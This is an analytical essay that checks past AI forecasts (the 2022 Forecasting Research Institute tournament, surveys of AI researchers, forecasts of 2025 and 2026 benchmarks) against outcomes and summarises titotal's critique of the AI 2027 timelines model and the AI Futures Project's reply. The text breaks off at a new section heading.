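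From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

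The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
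| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. One wrong judgement about that pace could have caused every miss, so the misses in the table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

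The participants who underestimated AI were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of CO2 from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

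Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving variables or unlikely events, which did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

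The organisers had also hoped to learn whose forecasts of the distant future to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. A modest correlation would be hard to detect with so few questions, many of them related. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

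### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know the technology better than most superforecasters, though few have practised forecasting. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and compare them with earlier rounds of the survey. Respondents gave dates for when human-level AI would be feasible, whether or not anyone had adopted it, and the researchers combined their answers into these medians:

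| Survey year | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date in the first column moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Yet for 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. A date nearly four decades away has more room to move, but it is still odd that researchers revised their view of the final goal so much more than their view of the steps towards it.

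The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents for the years by which they thought human-level AI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The median wait was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight. But the difference in wording can't explain the shift since 2022, because even 34 years is shorter than the earlier survey's combined figure of 37.

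The researchers also had to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement, so the published median depends on the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' answers.

An early check of these surveys was encouraging. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 forecasts with what AI could do by 2023, and found that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals: AI had still not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. A calibrated group should expect about one such miss in 12 milestones.

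### The Riemann hypothesis

The researchers' forecasts for mathematics have held up much worse. In 2023 they expected AI to solve long-standing open problems by about 2050. Their examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Despite another year of AI progress, a similar survey in December 2024 gave a later median of about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

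On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Researchers had predicted a wait of 30 years, but it took less than two.

Other forecasters were only slightly closer. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant, that would imply a chance of less than 10% by the end of 2026.

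Some of these forecasts may not resolve until much later. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided much of Claude's approach, so the Riemann proof may not count. A forecaster who predicted a late date could therefore score well on this question despite having badly misjudged what AI could do in mathematics.

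### One-year forecasts for 2025

Shorter forecasts were often much better. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

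| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
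| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before that announcement and about 10% above it afterward, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error.

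Some respondents seem not to have extended the existing trend on Cybench. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. This second group was predicting the companies' decision as well as the models' ability, and got the decision wrong.

Forecasters underestimated revenue the most, by a factor of 1.9. About half of this error, on a logarithmic scale, came from out-of-date information. The survey organisers had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic alone were making about $6.4 billion a year, 1.36 times as much. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth.

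Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

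People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the AI research benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not indicate whose long-range forecast was better.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

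Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. In October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's against 18 months of progress:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
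| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(The 53% and the 33% for GPT-5.2 probably refer to different sets of problems, since the test changes regularly.)

Todd's 32% was surprisingly low, since respondents to the earlier survey had forecast 40% for a date one year earlier. He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also treated all benchmark points as equally hard to gain.

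Test scores are better measured by the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved. Doubling the odds raises a score of 2% to about 4%, and a score of 40% to about 57%. During 2025 the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds by 34. Multiplying them by 34 again in 2026 would bring the score to 96%, close to the 94% that models reached in September, while adding the same number of percentage points again would give only 79%. This calculation benefits from hindsight. Also, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so some of the rise may come from better questions.

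Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that what they promised in six months usually took between six and 18. That could triple the wait, but the error would usually be a year or less. Company leaders have inside information and decide what to spend, so their forecasts, like the chip makers', are partly plans. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually fast scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

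Even after seeing much of this progress, forecasters still underestimated its pace. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

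Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over those eight months would mean doubling about every seven months, the rate METR originally estimated for 2019 to early 2025. The experts' median was therefore close to an extension of that trend, but horizons had since been growing faster.

The same survey asked about AGI, which LEAP defined as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters said 80% and 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date is conditional, their overall chance of AGI by then is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, though news reports could easily present it as 50%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

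### How wide the intervals should have been

Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with 90% intervals instead of single numbers. Carlini (2025) tested the answers before any of them came due. If nine in ten of the intervals given in answer to a question are to contain the truth, some value must lie inside nine in ten of them. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, no value lay inside more than about half of the intervals, so at least about half of the respondents would be wrong whatever happened.

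A calibrated group could fail this test on one question if the same news misled everyone, but Carlini saw this overconfidence throughout the survey. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Anyone unsure could have given a very wide range, and at least one person did, from $2 billion to $20 trillion.

Respondents to the survey on 2025 did much better. The table shows how often their 80% intervals contained the result, from Epoch AI's figures:

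| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result, close to the 80% that respondents had claimed. Fewer than half of those who answered each question gave a usable interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. They also forecast only a year ahead, while Carlini's readers forecast up to six years ahead. There were only seven outcomes, so the share could easily have been higher or lower in another year.

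Experts also disagree with each other more than you would expect from their own intervals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If variation means variance, the whole panel's spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's, so a reader who consults one expert should probably widen that expert's interval by a similar amount.

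### From benchmark scores to the economy

Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of AI capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. Anyone who correctly predicted the FrontierMath score and concluded from it that unemployment would rise sharply would have been wrong about unemployment.

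The rise in revenue does not contradict this. The combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion in July 2026, but that is only about a third of one per cent of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. Revenue can exceed forecasts for years before it is large enough to show up in national statistics. Customers may also be replacing other software or experimenting with tools that have not yet made them more productive.

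Benchmark tasks are also usually tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and rarely require several jobs at once, unlike AI research in a company with millions of lines of code. It also suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

People who disagree about the future economy may mostly be disagreeing about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of American adults with those of Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Both groups could still be wrong about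 the link. Firms may take years to reorganise, or may use AI to produce more instead of employing fewer people, and the first 18 months of forecasts provide little evidence about what will happen when AI can do far more.

### Whether to correct for the underestimates

How strongly this record supports moving AI forecasts earlier depends on how many independent mistakes it contains. Suppose an unbiased group has a 50% chance of underestimating progress on any question, a biased group has a 90% chance, and a group is initially equally likely to be either kind. After ten underestimates on unrelated questions, the chance that the group is biased would be 99.7%. If one surprise about the pace of progress caused all ten, they should count as a single observation, and the chance would be 64%. The 2022 tournament and the LEAP forecasts cover different periods, so two observations may be a fair count.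 That gives 76%, which is a reason to move forecasts earlier but leaves considerable doubt.

Scoring forecasts before their target dates also exaggerates the bias. If a model passes the score forecast for December by September, the forecast was too low, but we can't tell that a forecast was too high until December. Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, and he notes that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still prove too high. The problem is worse for forecasts of when a milestone will be reached. If a milestone is expected in 2050, we can already see whether it came early, but we must wait until 2050 to see whether it is late. The tournament's 38 questions are better evidence, because the organisers scored them on dates they had set in advance.

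Older results don't support a permanent correction. Researchers in 2016 were too early as often as they were too late, so halving all their predicted waiting times would probably have made them too early on most milestones. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters who were too bullish in an earlier Metaculus contest tended to miss by a lot. Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, but that is too few questions to settle whether they were well calibrated, according to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*.

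How large a correction should be is also unclear. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved about 15 times sooner than researchers expected, while the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 needed no correction. Dividing the LEAP experts' remaining wait for AGI by two would move their conditional median from 2050 to 2038, and dividing it by five would move the median to 2031. The record doesn't show which divisor is right for a milestone so different from a test score.

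Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he changed his method at the end of 2025. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Moving that date earlier because forecasters underestimated progress in 2025 would count the same evidence twice. There is a better case for correcting the forecasts of groups like the LEAP panel, which still underestimated progress in spring 2026.

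It makes more sense for those groups to change their method than to subtract a fixed number of years from their forecasts. They could start from the recent trend, measure it on a scale such as odds or doublings, and require a specific reason before predicting a slowdown. Simple trend extrapolation was at least as accurate as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, even after the organisers combined their answers. But trends can slow down, as the growth of solar power did, and once a model solves nearly every problem on a test, there is no trend left to extend. Correcting forecasts of test scores also gives no reason to expect an earlier effect on employment, where forecasts of little change have been right so far.

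## A physicist's critique of the AI 2027 model and the authors' reply

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI far surpasses human abilities in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. The story drew on a model that used trends in AI test results to estimate a date. That June, a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal (2025) examined the model's code and assumptions in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and concluded that nobody should base decisions on the model. The group conceded several errors but defended its attempt to forecast.

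### A forecast of superhuman coders

For *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. The system does not have to decide which research is worth doing.

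Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. In early 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but about every 3.5 months since 2024, and the two forecasters settled on 4.5. They then judged what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months of full-time work, or 240 hours. Lifland chose 10 years, or 20,000 hours, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and gave an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. At 4.5 months per doubling, horizons would reach Jurkovic's threshold in about 45 months and Lifland's in about 73.

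Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and adds time for further steps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. The central estimates for these steps total about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. Nobody could check these estimates because no AI had yet completed the steps.

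For each method, a computer drew values at random from the forecasters' ranges thousands of times and recorded the resulting dates. The table gives medians and 80% intervals:

| Basis of the forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| RE-Bench and further steps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
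| Adjusted for other factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of the adjusted medians. But when the group published the story, 2027 was the mode of its forecast, meaning the most likely year.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave a 45% chance that horizons would keep doubling at a steady pace, 45% that each doubling would take less time than the last (superexponential growth), and 10% that each would take more. Many curves are superexponential, and Lifland and Jurkovic used one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Their write-up gave no equation, so titotal derived one.

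Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The first n doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + … + T₀(1 − a)^(n−1) = T₀(1 − (1 − a)^n)/a.

Setting this equal to the elapsed time t gives (1 − a)^n = 1 − at/T₀. The horizon after n doublings is H₀·2^n, so solving for n gives

H(t) = H₀(1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − a)).

When a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/a, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months:

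| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year the two curves are still so close that measurement error could hide the difference.

The date when the superexponential curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can do at the outset. If that horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, the curve would pass Lifland's ten-year threshold only eight months later. According to titotal, a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond horizon in the full simulation and found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

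The value of *a* matters far more. The curve reaches infinity after 90 months if *a* is 5%, and after 22.5 months if it is 20%. Lifland and Jurkovic set *a* to 10% in every superexponential run.

### How AI speeds up its own development

Lifland and Jurkovic also expected AI to speed up AI research. They attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and applied the speed-up only to algorithms. Lifland estimated that algorithmic progress would run at about 1.1 times its normal speed at the start and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder existed.

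The code raised the speed by equal proportions between these values, so halfway through it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only for the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The table shows how much this changes the wait for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's central values and his four-month allowance for making the system fast and cheap enough:

| Growth in time horizons | No speed-up | Published code | Intended formula |
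|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 77 months | 40 months | 50 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 41 months | 21 months | 27 months |

Even the intended formula cuts the wait by about a third. It also makes the runs labelled "exponential" superexponential in calendar time, and titotal thought the label would mislead readers.

### Eleven data points and six futures

One of titotal's main complaints was that the model included no uncertainty about *a*. The model also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every run, although METR's estimate had wide error bars.

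When run backwards, the model's equations implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. With the speed-ups included, the central superexponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

The arguments that each doubling would take less time than the last were thin. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks would be easier for an AI than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the later step takes about 64% as long. But titotal doubted that the later step would be easier, because language models learn from examples and there are many more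 tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

In the second method, the RE-Bench trend had no direct effect on the result. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which suggested that AI would reach the required score in 2026. But they had to assume the curve's ceiling, and when titotal estimated it from the data instead, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. The forecasters entered their own dates into the simulation instead of using either curve, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

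METR had measured only 11 models, and titotal counted nine parameters in the first method and about 14 in the second. Eleven data points are too few to determine a forecast even with three parameters. One three-parameter curve that titotal fitted to the data reaches infinity before 2030, while another fits equally well and gives a horizon of a few months in 2030.

To show how much freedom a forecaster has, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points:

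| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's superexponential curve, with speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth gradually speeds up | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

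These dates range from about a year after the critique to never. titotal did not endorse any of the curves or consider them equally likely. (The first two have since failed, as the record 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours.)

titotal concluded that a model needs "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before people make decisions based on it, and that the AI 2027 model had neither. titotal did not object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but had seen people base life decisions on this one.

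### What the group conceded and what it defended

In a comment posted the same day, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and wrote that the criticisms would not move their overall median much, though Lifland later added that they might. AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025.

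Fixing the speed-up formula alone moved the first method's median by nine months. After the group also made corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group said revisions of this size were normal in a young field and still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

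Measured from April 2025, the median wait had nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. The new median was still well inside Lifland's original 80% interval, so readers who had noted the interval had to revise their expectations less than those who remembered only the year.

The group also dropped RE-Bench from its next model and withdrew the argument about release dates. It apologised for a widely shared graph of rising time horizons that had not come from the model. Correcting the speed-up formula made the superexponential curve fit past data much better, but the group admitted this was largely luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication. The same correction made the steady-doubling curve fit the earliest data worse.

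The reply is convincing about the 15-nanosecond test, which changed the starting horizon without changing the doubling time that should go with it. If doublings get shorter as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with much longer ones. If the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would take about 163 years to reach an infinite horizon, not 45 months.

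The group also defended the idea of an infinite horizon. METR measures tasks by how long people need to do them, so an AI that could reliably do every coding task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point. The group now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

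This argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it does not show when the doublings start to shorten or how quickly. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of different steps without first checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% shorter between weeks and years. If the first rate applied to the whole curve, it would reach infinity at 64 months, and if the second did, at 15 months. Lifland called this weak evidence but had found little better.

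The group defended the model's complexity by arguing that a forecaster who leaves out AI's help with research will have to adjust for it by intuition anyway, and that writing the assumption down is more transparent. The speed-up error supports the point about transparency, since titotal found it by reading the published code. But leaving a factor out of the equations would also have made it clearer how little evidence the data provided about it.

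Readers could easily have missed how much of the forecast was judgement. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, as posted on a research forum in April 2025, listed its assumptions and showed different forecasters' dates side by side, but had no general warning about this. In December, eight months after the story had spread, the authors added an accurate warning: "This forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty." They explained that there was not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

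### Is a weak model better than none?

Lifland and Kokotajlo described their model as the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. They argued that publishing it showed why they took 2027 seriously and gave other researchers something to improve. The blogger Zvi agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a wrong answer at length and listening to the corrections is a good way to get thoughtful criticism.

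In the comments under titotal's essay, Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should use instead. titotal had declined to propose one, expecting it to be shaky too. Gregory Lewis replied that anyone who wants models should use many different ones, including some in which progress stalls, and give the AI 2027 model very little weight. Peter Wildeford had made a simpler forecast from METR's data, with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance for 2027, and thought many of the objections didn't apply to it. In January 2026 titotal commented that METR's plain exponential had held up well so far, though time horizons later grew faster than METR's long-run trend.

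Another commenter, JWS, argued that a bad model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. In the 2010s European politicians justified austerity with a paper on government debt that became much less convincing once other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error.

Whether a weak model helps depends on how much weight people give it. Suppose a reader's own guess and a model are both unbiased, their errors are unrelated, and the model's typical error is twice as large. If the reader gives the model a weight w, the typical error of the combined estimate, as a multiple of the reader's own, is

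√((1 − w)² + 4w²).

Giving the model's forecast a weight of 20% alongside the reader's own guess reduces the error by about 11%. At 40% the benefit disappears, and at 100% the error doubles. This supports both Lifland and Kokotajlo's case for publishing and titotal's complaint about how people used the result. The benefit is smaller if the model's inputs come from the same intuitions as the reader's guess, as was largely true for Lifland and Kokotajlo.

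### What robust plans require

The physicist, titotal, recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" rather than offering a better model, and warned against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. The AI Futures Project agreed with this advice but argued that nobody can follow it without some idea of the probabilities.

Its example is a student deciding whether to go to law school. Suppose the degree costs $300,000, including lost wages, and adds $600,000 to lifetime earnings unless AI makes it worthless first. The degree pays off on average if the chance of that is below 50%. A student who enrols for the money is acting as if the chance were below 50%, even if they refuse to give a probability. But the student does not need a precise forecast, since 10% and 30% lead to the same choice.

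People who are extremely uncertain about when AGI will arrive can also give very different forecasts. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years gives it a 1% chance in the next ten, while someone who gives weight to the expectations of AI company staff might say 30% or more.

A commenter on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a forum copy of the reply, suggested a more exact meaning for robustness. The planner considers every reasonable probability, works out each plan's worst average result, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. Suppose the student could also study part-time, for a smaller gain and a smaller loss:

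| Plan | Gain if AI comes late | Gain if AI comes early | Worst average, early chance 10–30% | Worst average, 10–60% | Worst average, 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study full-time | $300,000 | −$300,000 | $120,000 | −$60,000 | −$240,000 |
| Study part-time | $150,000 | −$50,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
| No degree | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The robust choice is full-time study for the narrowest range, part-time study for the middle one and no degree for the widest. The student still has to decide which probabilities are reasonable. The commenter thought even a poor model could help narrow the range. Comparing several models, such as titotal's six curves, would make it harder to narrow it too far.

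One reader who admired titotal's technical work objected to titotal's advice because doing nothing is also a bet. AI has not changed most people's plans, and those who have changed theirs mostly did things like switching careers or putting off buying a house, which would do limited harm if AI came late. In government, the best plans for early and late arrival may differ so much that no compromise works well for both. Waiting for a reliable model could also mean getting one too late to use it. These are good reasons to act on rough evidence when a mistake is easy to reverse, but they are weaker for decisions such as delaying having children, which some people cannot reverse.

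### How much of the critique depends on physics

Although titotal contrasts the model with work in physics, most of the objections would apply in any quantitative field. An economist or an epidemiologist would also want error ranges on the most influential inputs, a check against past data, no more parameters than the data can support, and graphs that match the code.

The objection that the curve reaches infinity draws most directly on physics. When an equation gives an infinite answer, physicists usually conclude that they have used it outside the range where it works. titotal accepts that such a curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, and the simulation stops at Lifland's threshold. But by then horizons are doubling every 25 days, far faster than anything METR had measured.

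A forecast can meet titotal's standard through empirical validation alone, without a physical law behind it. Farmer and Lafond's error formula for technology costs passed such a test on 53 technologies. Nobody could have run a comparable test on forecasts of a superhuman coder in 2025, because there was only one short series of time horizons and no earlier milestone of the same kind. An AI safety researcher who commented on the group's reply thought it more than 50% likely that the most advanced AI would require a further breakthrough. Popper's argument suggests that past horizons are a poor guide to when that breakthrough would come.

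### Human decisions outside the equations

The two sides argued mostly about equations and said little about the people who would decide how fast to build a superhuman coder. The April forecast assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, large catastrophe or serious supply disruption. Lifland and Jurkovic did halve the growth rate of computing power from 2029, because they expected companies to find it harder to keep increasing their investment. Otherwise, the forecast accounted for human decisions mainly through its final adjustment, which was meant to cover influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics.

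This adjustment moved Lifland's median by one to three years, more than the coding error that titotal found. The forecasters did not explain in the write-up how they had arrived at it, so titotal left it out of the critique. They later said only that Lifland expected factors outside the models to cause delays more often than speed-ups. Other people could rerun the code with different values but could not check this adjustment.

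It was also unclear whether the adjusted forecast still assumed no deliberate slowdown. If it did, Lifland's 2030 was a conditional median, and a law pausing AI development would not prove it wrong. Otherwise, the median already included some chance of such a law. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specifies that the group's later forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

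## The AI 2027 team's predictions and revisions, April 2025 to November 2026

When titotal reviewed the AI 2027 model, hardly any of the story's predictions could be checked yet. The AI Futures Project has since graded some of them and revised its forecasts every few months. Its record is unusually easy to follow because the team gave numbers and explained most of its changes.

### Grading the story against 2025

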